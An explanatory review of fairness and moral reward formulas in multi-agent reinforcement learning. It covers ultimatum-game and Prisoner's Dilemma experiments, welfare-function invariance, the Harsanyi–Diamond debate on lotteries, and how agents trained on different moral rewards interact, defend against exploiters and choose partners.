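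Wei and colleagues mention two further weaknesses. If the agents seldom affect each other, the partner's rewards only add noise and slow learning. Their agents also tended not to punish free-riders, so the method may depend on everyone in the group having the same preferences.

### Keeping payoff and fairness apart

The CES formula merges payoff and fairness into one number before the agent learns. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two separate. Its agents play the ultimatum game. The proposer can offer 30%, 50% or 80% of the sum, and the responder chooses one of the same three figures as the lowest share it will accept.

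Each agent keeps two tables of Q-values, one for its own payoff and one for fairness. The fairness reward is a fixed bonus r if both players receive the same amount and 0 otherwise. To choose an action, the agent adds the two tables together with a weight ω on fairness:

(1 − ω) · Q(payoff) + ω · Q(fairness)

This is similar but not identical to training on a single reward with an equality bonus. Each table is updated as if the agent will next take the best action for that table's objective. The combined estimate can therefore include the highest payoff from one next action and the most equality from another, although the agent can take only one of them.

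Fairness made proposers more generous. In earlier work by the same group, selfish learners with this kind of memory already offered half about 85% of the time. As ω or r increased, proposers came to offer half almost every time.

The responders' behaviour was less predictable. At r = 0.2, most of them demanded half when ω was 0.2, but at ω = 0.5 they more often set the lowest threshold, 30%. At ω = 0.8, most again demanded half. Zhang and colleagues call the behaviour at moderate weights "forgiving".

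The rewards explain this pattern. When fairness has little weight, a proposer that knows the responder will accept 30% is tempted to offer 30%, so the responder does better by demanding more. At moderate weights the proposer offers half anyway, and a low threshold only matters when the proposer makes a low offer by accident, since agents choose at random in 1% of rounds. Accepting 30% is then worth 0.3(1 − ω) to the responder. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which counts as equal and is worth rω. Considering only that round, refusal becomes better once

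ω > 0.3 / (0.3 + r)

or 0.6 when r = 0.2, which lies between the two weights at which Zhang and colleagues observed opposite behaviour. A larger bonus lowers this threshold, and in their simulations too the changes came at lower weights when r was larger.

When ω approached 1, responders used all three thresholds about equally often. A responder that demands 80% from a proposer who offers half leaves both players with nothing but still receives the full fairness bonus. Keeping the objectives separate therefore does not prevent levelling down if the agent gives its own payoff no weight.

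An equality bonus also leaves fear in the running Prisoner's Dilemma. If an agent's reward is (1 − ω) times its own payoff, plus ωr when the payoffs are equal, greed is (1 − ω) − ωr and fear is (1 − ω) + ωr. With r = 1, greed disappears at ω = 1/2, but fear is still 1. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any weight because fear is always positive. The bonus is also the same whether both agents get 3 or both get 2, so only the payoff term makes 3 each better. The product and the minimum of the payoffs are higher for 3 each without such a term.

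In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave only the responder a fairness objective. The proposer maximised its own payoff and remembered only its own last offer. When responders put little weight on fairness, proposers offered 30% and responders accepted. As that weight grew, proposers switched to offering half because responders began refusing low offers. A selfish agent can thus learn to share equally if its partner values fairness and can refuse. The result also depended on memory. In the earlier work, selfish proposers that could remember the responder's last threshold mostly made fair offers, but proposers with the shorter memory made none when the responder put no weight on fairness.

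## What the formulas assume about units, zero points and time

Each formula turns several payoffs into one number, and the number's meaning depends on what the payoffs measure. The economist Amartya Sen formalised a test for this in 1970. A rule for judging outcomes should give the same ranking under any two sets of numbers that carry the same information, as lengths in inches and centimetres do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out three kinds of comparison that a rule may need. A level comparison shows whether one agent is at least as well off as another, a unit comparison shows how one agent's gain compares in size with another's loss, and a zero comparison shows whether an agent is above or below a meaningful zero.

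The table shows whether each formula always ranks outcomes in the same order after a change to the payoffs.

| Formula | Add 10 to everyone's payoffs | Add 10 to one agent's | Multiply everyone's by 10 | Multiply one agent's by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, altruism weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inequity aversion, minimum | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Payoff-ratio equality | No | No | Yes | No |
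| Product | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Own payoff with a target angle | No | No | No | No |

The sum requires comparable units but not comparable levels, because adding 10 points to one agent's payoffs raises every total by 10 and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Inequity aversion requires both, since the same 10 points would turn mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 3 each into 13 and 3, a difference the formula would penalize. The target-angle reward also requires both, and it is sensitive even to a change of scale shared by all agents, because it subtracts a penalty in radians from a payoff in points. If all payoffs rise tenfold, the penalty weight needed for cooperation with a cooperator rises from 1.85 to 18.5.

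A designer can't escape the problem by refusing to compare agents, according to results by Kenneth Arrow and Sen that Blackorby and Bossert (2004) survey in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Suppose each agent's payoffs have their own arbitrary unit and zero. A choice between two outcomes involves two numbers per agent, and changing the unit and zero can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. The rule can therefore depend only on which outcome each agent prefers. The only continuous rule that still ranks an outcome higher when every agent gains is dictatorship, which always follows the same agent's preference.

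Allowing comparisons between agents makes the familiar formulas possible again. Suppose units and levels are comparable, the zero is arbitrary, and there are at least three agents. The sum is then the only continuous rule that treats all agents alike, ranks an outcome higher when some agent gains and none loses, and ignores agents the choice doesn't affect.

### Moving the zero and changing the unit

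Adding 10 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives 14, 13, 12 and 11. Greed and fear are both still 1, but the ratio score for one-sided defection rises from 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 to 1 − 3/25 = 0.88. An egalitarian agent still does best by matching its partner, but a mismatch now lowers its score by 0.12 instead of 0.6. A designer who adds this score to the agent's own payoff would need to give it five times the weight to get the same effect.

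The product ranks the outcomes differently after the change. It was 4 for both one-sided and mutual defection, but is now 154 for one-sided defection and 144 for mutual defection, so an agent rewarded with the product should cooperate with a defector. The product behaves more like the sum as the constant grows. The altruism threshold of Xu and colleagues rises from 0.26 to 0.44, close to the 0.5 that applies without logarithms.

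Changing one agent's unit has opposite effects on the two formulas. Suppose the row player's payoffs are in cents and the column player's in dimes.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 30, 3 | 33 | 90 |
| Only the row player defects | 40, 1 | 41 | 40 |
| Only the column player defects | 10, 4 | 14 | 40 |
| Both defect | 20, 2 | 22 | 40 |

The sum is now highest when the row player exploits the other. Every product is ten times its original value, so the ranking of outcomes by product stays the same. A designer could therefore use the product for agents whose payoffs measure different things, such as money and time, as long as each has a meaningful zero.

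### Fines and empty steps

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents receive no reward on most steps, and a fine makes payoffs negative. If neither of two agents eats an apple, the ratio score is 1 − 0/0, which is undefined. If only one eats, the score is 0, however evenly the two share apples over time. When one agent fines the other, their payoffs of −1 and −50 give a score of 1 + 49/51, or 1.96, though the maximum should be 1. The angle arctan(y/x) has a similar fault when a designer applies it to a single step. Since −50/−1 is 50, the angle is 89°, which makes fining another agent look like almost perfect altruism. The logarithm is undefined for zero or negative payoffs.

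One repair is to shift all payoffs by a constant. Xu and colleagues subtract the lowest possible payoff in their general definition, but when they derive their thresholds they skip this step and assume positive payoffs instead. In the running example, the shift gives payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The exploited player then gets zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so any positive weight on the logarithm of the partner's payoff makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

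Mohamed and colleagues add an offset of 5 to each payoff when they score trained groups by Nash welfare. In the running example, one-sided and mutual defection have the same plain product, but with the offset the products are 54 and 49, so one-sided defection ranks higher. The offset also lets them score groups in which an agent makes a loss. In Escape Room with seven agents, a setting that reached 72% of the best total had higher Nash welfare than a more productive one that left the poorest agent with a loss.

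In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei and colleagues apply the CES formula separately to gains and losses, then subtract the result for losses from the result for gains. This reverses the preference for equality when agents lose. With equal weights and an exponent of 1/2, a loss of 2 for each of two agents gives a utility of −2, while a loss of 4 for one and nothing for the other gives −1, so an agent with this reward would rather have one agent bear the whole loss. With a negative exponent, a gain of 100 for one agent and a loss of 50 for another give a utility of 0, because the gains and the losses each include a zero, and a single zero makes the CES result zero.

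A theorem in Blackorby and Bossert's survey suggests that the reversal is hard to avoid. It covers rules that have the properties listed above for the sum, but for utilities that have a meaningful zero and can be rescaled only by a common factor. With three or more agents, every such rule adds up the gains, each raised to a power r, and subtracts β times the sum of the losses, each raised to the same power. If r is below 1, the rule favours equal gains and concentrated losses. If r is above 1, it favours concentrated gains and equal losses. If r is 1, it is the ordinary sum, except that losses can count more than gains.

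A designer who wants to favour equality among both gains and losses can give up the free choice of unit instead. The Kolm-Pollak rule, also in the survey, maximises

−(e^(−γx) + e^(−γy))

where a larger γ gives more priority to the poorer agent. (This γ is not the discount factor.) The rule accepts negative payoffs, and adding a constant to everyone's payoffs doesn't change its ranking. In the running example it ranks one-sided defection above mutual defection if γ is below 0.48. If all payoffs rise tenfold, that threshold falls to 0.048, so the designer has to choose γ again whenever the unit changes.

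### One round or the whole episode

If two agents take turns exploiting each other for payoffs of 4 and 1, their ratio score depends on the period it covers.

| Payoffs compared | Ratio score |
|---|---|
| Each round separately | 0.4 |
| Smoothed traces that keep 95% of their value each round | 0.98 |
| Discounted future payoffs, with a discount factor of 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Totals over two rounds | 1 |

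The traces that Hughes and colleagues use never become equal. After many rounds, the agent that has just received 4 is ahead by 3/(1 + 0.95), or about 1.5 points, and in the next round it falls behind by the same amount. An inequity-averse agent therefore receives a penalty for envy or guilt in every round, even though the agents' total rewards are equal after every second round.

The period can also change which behaviour the objective favours. If T rises from 4 to 6, taking turns gives each agent 7 points over two rounds, and mutual cooperation gives each 6. The product of the agents' points is higher for cooperation when calculated round by round (9 against 6), but higher for taking turns when calculated from the two-round totals (49 against 36). Xu and colleagues criticise many reward-shaping methods for rewarding fairness at each instant and neglecting the trajectory as a whole.

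Longer periods, however, can hide long spells of deprivation. If one agent eats an apple at every step in the first half of a 100-step episode and the other does so in the second half, their totals are equal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first agent's apples are worth 39.5 at the start of the episode and the second's 23.9, for a ratio score of 0.75. But discounting reduces the value of the second agent's apples whether or not waiting harms it.

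Traces leave out future rewards. Wei and colleagues use discounted returns, which leave out past rewards because their formula starts afresh at each step. An agent that has received nothing so far therefore gets no priority in the rest of the episode. Whole-episode returns include both past and future rewards, but they can't be calculated until the episode ends.

### Why a fair objective breaks the usual learning rule

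The Q-learning rule adds the current reward to the discounted value of the next state, regardless of what the agents earned before. This works because a return is a sum, which an objective such as the product of the agents' total payoffs is not. Suppose two agents share that objective over two rounds, and the only choice in the second round is which agent receives 4 and which receives 1. If the first round gave them 4 and 1, repeating that split gives totals of 8 and 2 and a product of 16, while reversing it gives 5 each and a product of 25. If the first round gave them 1 and 4 instead, the better second-round split is 4 and 1. The second round offers the same options in both cases, so an agent that sees only those options cannot learn one correct value for each.

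*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about the generalized Gini function, applied to the expected returns of several objectives. The score depends on the whole trajectory and cannot be written as a sum of scalar per-step rewards. The paper therefore aims to adjust policies at deployment.

Another solution is to add everyone's running totals to the state. This makes the learning rule work again, but the number of states grows quickly with the length of the game and the number of agents. Summing the logarithms of each step's payoffs also works, but it changes the goal to fairness at every step. Xu and colleagues' separate critics avoid the problem because each predicts a single agent's return, which is still an ordinary sum.

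### Equal chances or equal results

Those critics predict expected returns, which can be equal across a group even when the actual returns are very unequal. Suppose two agents can either receive 4 points each or flip a coin that gives the winner 10 points and the loser nothing. The flip gives each agent an expected payoff of 5, so the product of expected payoffs is 25, compared with 16 for the safe option. But the product of actual payoffs after the flip is always 0, so the two products rank the options differently. The sum avoids this conflict because the expected total equals the total of the expected payoffs.

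Economists call the first approach ex ante (judging prospects before the result is known) and the second ex post. Recent work on learning uses both. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines the minimum, the generalized Gini function and Nash welfare over expected returns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* argues that maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment, so a designer must maximise the welfare of expected returns instead.

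In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the rewards over the rounds. Earlier papers averaged over the program's random choices before taking this mean, whereas *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) takes it over the trajectory that actually occurs. Suppose a program chooses with equal probability between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, for two rounds. The earlier method gives 0.5, the geometric mean of two expected rewards of 0.5. The new method gives 0 in three quarters of trajectories, because at least one round brings no reward.

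Xu and colleagues mix the two approaches in their objective. They take the logarithm of each agent's expected return from a given starting position, then average over starting positions. An agent that starts far from the apples therefore gets extra weight, while bad luck later in the episode affects the objective only through the expected return.

The ethical dispute about lotteries began with the economist John Harsanyi. *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) recounts how his papers of 1953 and 1955 built a theory of social welfare on the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which a rational person ranks gambles by their expected utility. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes that every individual and society as a whole rank gambles this way, and that society prefers one gamble to another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers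 the other. It follows that society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumptions in 1967 with an example in which two people have equal claims to one indivisible good. If society is indifferent to which of them gets it, the assumptions imply that society must also be indifferent between giving it to the first person outright and flipping a coin. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) cites a shipwreck case of 1841, in which crew members forced passengers out of an overloaded boat. The judge held that they should have drawn lots.

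In a 1975 reply, Harsanyi asked why society should add lotteries when birth and personal history already distribute talents and luck at random. Another objection is that anyone who values the coin flip should want to flip again after it produces a winner, and so would never hand over the good. Epstein and Segal answer that the first flip has already met the loser's claim to a fair chance. A second flip is worthwhile only if the two claims are still equal, and the same applies to a lottery held after birth and personal history have distributed luck.

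Their answer requires society to remember chances that did not come true, as another of their examples shows. A coin flip decides which of two people gets an indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it. There are also two units of money to divide between them. One unit is worth 2 to a person and both are worth 3. The objective is the product of the two people's utilities. Before the coin flip, the best plan is to give each person one unit of money, which makes each expected utility 7 and the product 49. Giving both units to the loser would make each expected utility 6.5 and the product about 42.

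Once the first person has won, however, following the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2 and a product of 24, while giving both units of money to the loser gives 10 and 3 and a product of 30. A society that applied the same formula again would abandon its plan. Epstein and Segal avoid this by changing the objective after the flip to

u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂

The added weights are the utilities that the other person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. The original plan now scores 172 and the alternative 156. A learning agent that recalculates a fair objective mid-episode has the same problem. Xu and colleagues avoid it by dividing by expected returns from the start of the game instead of from the current step.

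The philosopher John Broome proposed keeping Harsanyi's framework by including fair treatment, if it matters, in the description of an outcome. Getting the good after a fair lottery is then a different outcome from getting it by decree. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, agree that outcomes must be described carefully, but point out that this doesn't settle which descriptions to use or whether they are consistent. They find that few combinations of views about risk and inequality can justify Diamond's preference. The one they favour treats chances as goods in their own right, so a 50% chance of a kidney can be worth more than half the value of a kidney.

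Whether a formula rates trained agents' returns as equal depends on which randomness the designer averages over. If a coin flip decides who eats in each episode, the returns even out over many episodes. But training can fix the roles, as it did for the givers and takers in McKee and colleagues' selfless populations. Every agent may have had the same expected return before training, but afterwards the givers lose in every episode.

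### Do game points measure welfare?

Dividing points equally divides welfare equally only if points measure welfare. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that a single reward can represent moral considerations. Different moral objectives usually have no common scale, so the result of combining them depends on the units the designer happened to choose. They would keep the objectives separate and report the trade-offs, though they concede that someone must still choose a policy and that the mathematics does not determine which one. They also ask whether standard reinforcement learning can avoid reducing ethical guidance to one number.

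Harsanyi's critics raised a similar doubt about his utilities. Suppose a person is indifferent between 4 points for certain and a coin flip between 16 and 0. On the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, the step from 0 to 4 is then worth as much as the step from 4 to 16. Sen and John Weymark objected that this equality may reflect only the person's caution about risk, while a utilitarian needs to add up well-being. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepted that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but he did not think that this rescued Harsanyi's conclusion.

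In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not pick out one precise numerical scale. On her view, Harsanyi proposed a way to make a vague term exact and did not confuse his utilities with some other well-defined quantity, so the dispute is about the meaning of a word.

Modellers can make a similar argument for reward. A standard learning agent maximises its expected return, so it is indifferent between 4 points for certain and a coin flip between 8 and nothing. Its points are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities by construction, but they are still not comparable between agents. Multiplying one agent's payoffs by 10 leaves its own best policy unchanged, so observing its choices cannot reveal which unit is correct. Yet the change gives that agent ten times the influence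 on a sum of payoffs.

They can also treat apples as resources, without making any claim about welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparing resources may be less morally problematic than comparing satisfied desires, and that John Rawls applied his principle for the worst-off to basic goods rather than welfare. This reading suits games in which every apple is worth one point to everyone. It is harder to apply when agents differ, as in the Clean Up experiment where Mohamed and colleagues doubled the value of apples for two of the five agents. Equalizing resources would give all five the same number of apples, while equalizing points would give more apples to the three agents that gain less from each one, much as equalizing satisfaction would give more resources to the encyclopedia's example of a person who finds only caviar satisfactory. For a given harvest, total points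 are highest when the other two agents get every apple.

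## What happens when agents with different moral rewards meet

Most of the experiments so far gave every agent in a group the same reward formula, or varied only its strength. Different designers will probably choose different formulas, or none, so their agents will meet partners trained on different rewards. In 2023, Tennant and colleagues tested such encounters by pairing six kinds of agent in every possible combination.

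### Six agents in three games

The selfish agent's reward is its own payoff, the utilitarian agent's is the players' total payoff, and the egalitarian agent's is a ratio that measures how equal the payoffs are. A norm-following agent ("Deontological" in the paper) loses 5 points if it defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round. A kind agent gains 5 points whenever it cooperates, and a mixed agent's reward combines the equality score with a bonus for cooperating.

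The six types make 21 pairings. Each pair played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt for 10,000 rounds, in 100 separate runs, with both players using Q-learning. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in each outcome. It groups the utilitarian, norm-following, kind and mixed agents as "cooperative" because they behaved almost identically.

| Pair | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
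|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, cooperative | both cooperate 100% | both cooperate 100% | both cooperate 100% |
| Selfish, cooperative | selfish agent exploits 100% | selfish agent exploits 56–57%, both cooperate in the rest | selfish agent exploits up to 43%, both cooperate in over 55% |
| Selfish, selfish | both defect 100% | both cooperate 21%, both defect in at most 25% | both defect 36% |
| Selfish, egalitarian | both defect 100% | both cooperate 34%, both defect in at most 25% | both cooperate 45%, both defect 42% |
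| Egalitarian, cooperative | egalitarian agent exploits 15–20% | little exploitation | egalitarian agent exploits 13%, both cooperate 83% |
| Egalitarian, egalitarian | both defect 50% | both defect 40% | both defect 48% |

(One sentence in the paper also gives the egalitarian agent an exploitation rate of 56–57% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Another reports little exploitation among non-selfish agents in that game, so the figure probably belongs to the selfish agent alone.)

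A utilitarian agent that is exploited in the Prisoner's Dilemma has still learned to maximize its reward, because the two players' payoffs total 5, compared with 4 if both defect. The kind agent also earns its reward when exploited, since its bonus does not depend on who its partner is.

The norm-following agent's cooperation with selfish partners is harder to explain, because its reward doesn't favour cooperating with defectors. After a partner defects, cooperating and defecting both earn 0. All the agent's estimates start at 0 and no reward is above 0, so the estimates for both actions in that situation stay at 0 throughout training. The agent therefore presumably cooperates because of how the program breaks ties. If ties had gone to defection, the same reward would have produced tit for tat, and a selfish partner would have had a reason to cooperate, as it does against grim trigger.

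Tennant and colleagues attribute the milder results in the other two games, the Stag Hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma, to the absence of greed in the first and fear in the second. But in the Stag Hunt, a selfish agent whose partner always hunts stag has nothing to fear and earns 5 by joining in and only 4 by hunting hare, yet up to 43% of such runs ended with the selfish agent hunting hare. A more likely reason is that both actions earn 3 on average while the partner still moves at random. The agent's estimates start at 0 and rise with practice, so whichever action it tries more often looks better. By the time the partner has become reliable, the agent explores little and has few chances to correct the mistake. The same tie in the Volunteer's Dilemma helps the partner, because a fully trained selfish agent would exploit a constant cooperator in every run.

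### Slow learning or indifference?

Tennant and colleagues attribute the egalitarian agent's defections to slow convergence, and report that it learns to cooperate fully if trained for long enough. This explanation holds when the partner already cooperates. Exploiting such a partner lowers the agent's own moral reward, so more training can correct the mistake, as it did in the longer runs described earlier.

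Two egalitarian agents receive the same reward for mutual cooperation as for mutual defection, so longer training should still leave about as many pairs defecting as cooperating. Slow convergence therefore cannot explain their partial cooperation, which the same researchers attribute to this tie in a later paper. When an egalitarian agent meets a selfish one, mutual defection is likewise the best it can do by its own standard.

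The egalitarian agent's only goal was equality, yet in all three games it produced less equality, averaged over all its partners, than the four cooperative types did. Its advantage appears when the partner is selfish. Suppose a share q of potential partners are selfish and the rest utilitarian, and that training has run long enough to end the accidental exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a utilitarian agent and its partner then earn an average total of 6 − q, and the lower of their two payoffs averages 3 − 2q. The corresponding figures for an egalitarian agent are 6 − 2q and 3 − q. The utilitarian agent therefore produces more in total, while the egalitarian agent does more for the worse-off player, often itself.

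### Mixing equality with kindness

The mixed agent receives β times the equality score, plus 1 − β whenever it cooperates. Tennant and colleagues hoped that combining virtues would come closer to what virtue ethics recommends than using a single one. With equal weights, however, the mixed agent behaved just like the kind agent.

On paper, other weights do much better. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the effective game has

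greed = 0.4β − 1

fear = 1.6β − 1

so when β is between 0.625 and 1, the agent should cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Unlike the purely egalitarian agent, it also prefers mutual cooperation, which scores 1, to mutual defection, which scores β. At β = 0.7 it should cooperate if it thinks its partner will do so with a probability above 14%, compared with 50% for pure equality. The Stag Hunt gives the same range of weights, and in the Volunteer's Dilemma the range starts at 0.7.

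The learners did not benefit from this range. They defended themselves only when β was above 0.8, and then acted like purely egalitarian agents.

### Sixteen agents that choose their partners

Agents in pairs that play each other 10,000 times cannot avoid an exploiter. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let 16 agents choose their partners. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with it. Agents could not refuse to play when picked. The payoffs were T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0. Each agent used deep Q-learning to train two neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing.

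The populations included the selfish agent, four of the moral agents from the earlier study (all but the mixed one) and an anti-social opposite of each of the four. The opposite of the utilitarian agent tries to minimise the total payoff, and the opposite of the egalitarian agent tries to maximise inequality. The other two are a malicious agent, which earns 5 points for defecting against a player whose last move was to cooperate, and an aggressive agent, which earns 5 points whenever it defects. Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. Tennant and colleagues ran each population 20 times.

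Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, when most agents were utilitarian or kind. It was about 60% when most followed norms, and lowest when most minimised the total payoff. Much of this reflects who was in the group, because ten of the 16 agents in each of the first three populations were utilitarian, norm-following or kind, and these types all learned to cooperate almost always. If every agent had played equally often, these ten alone would have brought cooperation to about 62%. So even a cooperative majority changed the behaviour of the other agents only a little.

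Norm-following agents cooperated almost from the start, while utilitarian agents took much longer, and cooperation in their population settled at its final level only after about 13,000 episodes. Kind agents defected increasingly often for a time before they returned to cooperation.

### What moved the selfish agents

In most populations, the selfish agents defected nearly all the time. A utilitarian majority drew some cooperation from them early on, but their cooperation had fallen to about 10% by the second half of training. Only an egalitarian majority had a lasting effect, and the selfish agent in that population cooperated in nearly 40% of its games. This is surprising because selfish and egalitarian agents always ended in mutual defection when they played the Prisoner's Dilemma in fixed pairs.

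Tennant and colleagues suggest that the selfish agent followed the egalitarian agents, which cooperated about 40% of the time in this population. This cannot be the whole explanation, because defecting still earns one point more per round than cooperating if a partner cooperates 40% of the time whatever the selfish agent does.

The egalitarian agents probably made their cooperation depend on the selfish agent's record. They are rewarded for matching their partner's move and can see its last one, so if they expect it to repeat that move, they will copy it. With these payoffs, an agent loses one point by cooperating and gains three when its partner cooperates. The selfish agent therefore benefits from cooperating if doing so raises the chance of cooperation from its next partner by more than about a third. Utilitarian and kind agents cooperate with everyone they play, so they can create this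 incentive only through their choice of partner.

The result is still weak evidence for using egalitarian agents to reform selfish ones. The egalitarian population had only one selfish agent, and cooperation fluctuated more there than in the population of mostly inequality-seekers. The egalitarian population's equality score never rose above 0.7, and mutual defection contributed as much to that score as mutual cooperation did.

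### Why norm-following agents chose defectors

The norm-following agents mostly picked aggressive partners and partners rewarded for minimising the total payoff. These partners repeatedly defected against them, and the norm-following agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type but high moral rewards.

The agents avoided players who had last cooperated because their reward formula penalizes them only for defecting against such players. When playing, every agent makes a random choice 5% of the time, so even an agent that always tries to follow its norm defects by accident in 2.5% of its games. With a penalty of 5, it loses an average of 0.125 points per game against a cooperator and nothing against a constant defector.

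The anti-social agents thus did well in the population whose majority cooperated most reliably. Aggressive agents and those that minimised the total payoff earned especially high game payoffs there, partly because the majority kept choosing them as partners. Each such choice also gave a defector an extra game, which helps explain why this population cooperated less than the utilitarian one despite having just as many committed cooperators. All nine populations contained all four anti-social types, so the experiment does not show how norm-following agents would behave without them.

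A utilitarian agent benefits from seeking out cooperators, because with these payoffs it gets a reward of 6 from playing with a cooperator and 4 from playing with a defector. But selfish agents also choose partners, and when they made up most of the population, they often picked utilitarian, kind and norm-following agents and exploited them. Only the malicious and aggressive agents avoided the selfish ones. In general, pro-social agents earned less from the game than selfish and anti-social ones.

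### Adding self-interest

The simplest defence is to let the agent care somewhat more about its own payoff. Tennant and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers try rewards that mix selfish and moral aims. For a linear altruism weight, the payoffs determine whether this can work. The agent should keep cooperating with cooperators and stop cooperating with defectors, so its weight has to be high enough to remove greed but too low to remove fear. Such a weight exists only if

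R + P > T + S

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, R + P and T + S both equal 5, and in the 2024 version both equal 4. In these games, lowering the weight on the other player's payoff switches an agent directly from cooperating with everyone to defecting against everyone. In the harsher version with S = −1, R + P is 5 and T + S is 3, and any weight between 1/5 and 3/5 makes the agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

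Unlike the linear weight, a reward that also penalises inequality can make the distinction. Inequity aversion makes it if guilt is strong enough, and the reward in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* makes it if its exponent is low enough.

There is clearer experimental evidence that mixing selfish and selfless rewards helps a uniform group than that it protects the group from outsiders. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, simulated 100 agents that had to cross bridges to find food. They could share food and risk their own lives to rescue others from drowning. Agents that learned from a mixture of selfish and selfless goals had a death rate (deaths per day divided by five) of 1.84, compared with 3.04 for selfish agents, 2.22 for agents that sought praise and avoided blame, and 2.45 for agents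 that did not learn. All the agents in a run had the same goal, so the mixed agents never met selfish ones that could exploit them. Stenseke also did not test purely selfless agents, so it is unclear how much the self-interest contributed.

### Cooperating only while it pays

A designer can also keep the utilitarian goal and change when the agent acts on it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, set out to build agents that start by cooperating, respond to exploitation and are willing to cooperate again afterwards. Tit for tat does all this in a simple matrix game, but an agent using it must see its partner's move and know whether that move counts as cooperation, and it may be unable to do either in a game like Cleanup.

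Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, replaced the partner's moves with the agent's own results. They trained two policies by self-play, one on the sum of both players' payoffs and one on the agent's own payoff. When the agent meets a partner, it follows the sum-trained policy as long as its average payoff so far is above a threshold, and otherwise follows the selfish policy. The threshold is

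(1 − m) · (payoff when both cooperate) + m · (payoff when exploited)

where m sets how lenient the agent is.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the threshold is 3 − 2m, or 2.5 at m = 0.25. Against another cooperator, the agent averages 3 and keeps cooperating. Against a constant defector, it earns 1 in the first round, then defects and earns 2 in every later round. Its average never reaches 2.5, so it never cooperates again, and the defector's average falls towards 2.

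A partner can make amends, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". If a partner defects in the first round and then cooperates in the next two rounds while the agent defects, the agent earns 1, 4 and 4, an average of 3, and it cooperates again in the fourth round.

A partner can exploit the agent's leniency in this game. If the agent cooperates while its partner defects in a fraction f of rounds, the agent averages 3 − 2f, which stays above the threshold while f is less than m. At m = 0.25, a calculating partner could defect in almost a quarter of rounds without provoking a response. With m above 1/2, the threshold falls below 2. Mutual defection then lifts the agent's average above the threshold, so it occasionally resumes cooperating even with a constant defector.

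Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in the long run, the agent earns the cooperative payoff with a cooperative partner. They also prove that a partner who pushes the agent below its threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The proofs assume that average payoffs settle to the same values wherever the game starts. In one experiment, two agents fished on opposite sides of a lake, and neither could see whether the other was leaving young fish to mature. The conditional agents soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them and continued to cooperate with cooperators.

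Judging a partner by results takes longer when the results depend heavily on luck. Conditional cooperation worked well in a version of Pong where a player who scored gained 1 point and the other lost 2. The researchers then made the loss rarer but proportionally larger, so its expected size stayed the same. In short games, defectors could exploit the conditional cooperator before the losses appeared, whereas an earlier method that predicts the consequences of each action was not exploited. The guarantees cover partners that pursue their own payoff, but not ones that aim to do damage, like the anti-social agents in the 2024 populations.

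This method departs from the utilitarian reward whenever the agent punishes, because switching to defection against a defector lowers the total from 5 to 4. It serves the utilitarian aim only if enough partners respond by cooperating. The threat affects a selfish partner only if that partner is still learning or has learned against similar agents.

### Leaving defectors

An agent that can leave its partner can protect itself without defecting. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analysed selfish learners under several rules for changing partners. If pairs always stay together or always split up, the whole population ends up defecting. Cooperation can grow under a rule called Out-for-Tat, where a pair stays together only if both agents cooperated.

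A partner who has just cooperated is more likely than a stranger to cooperate next time. Suppose half the population always cooperates and the other half never does. An agent that cooperates has a 50% chance of meeting a cooperator, and if it does, it keeps that partner. Otherwise it draws a new partner, who has a 50% chance of being a cooperator. Its partner in the next round is therefore 75% likely to cooperate, compared with 50% if the agent had defected and had to draw again. The difference of 1/4 is the variance of cooperation rates in the population. If all agents were equally likely to cooperate, the variance would be zero and changing partners would not help.

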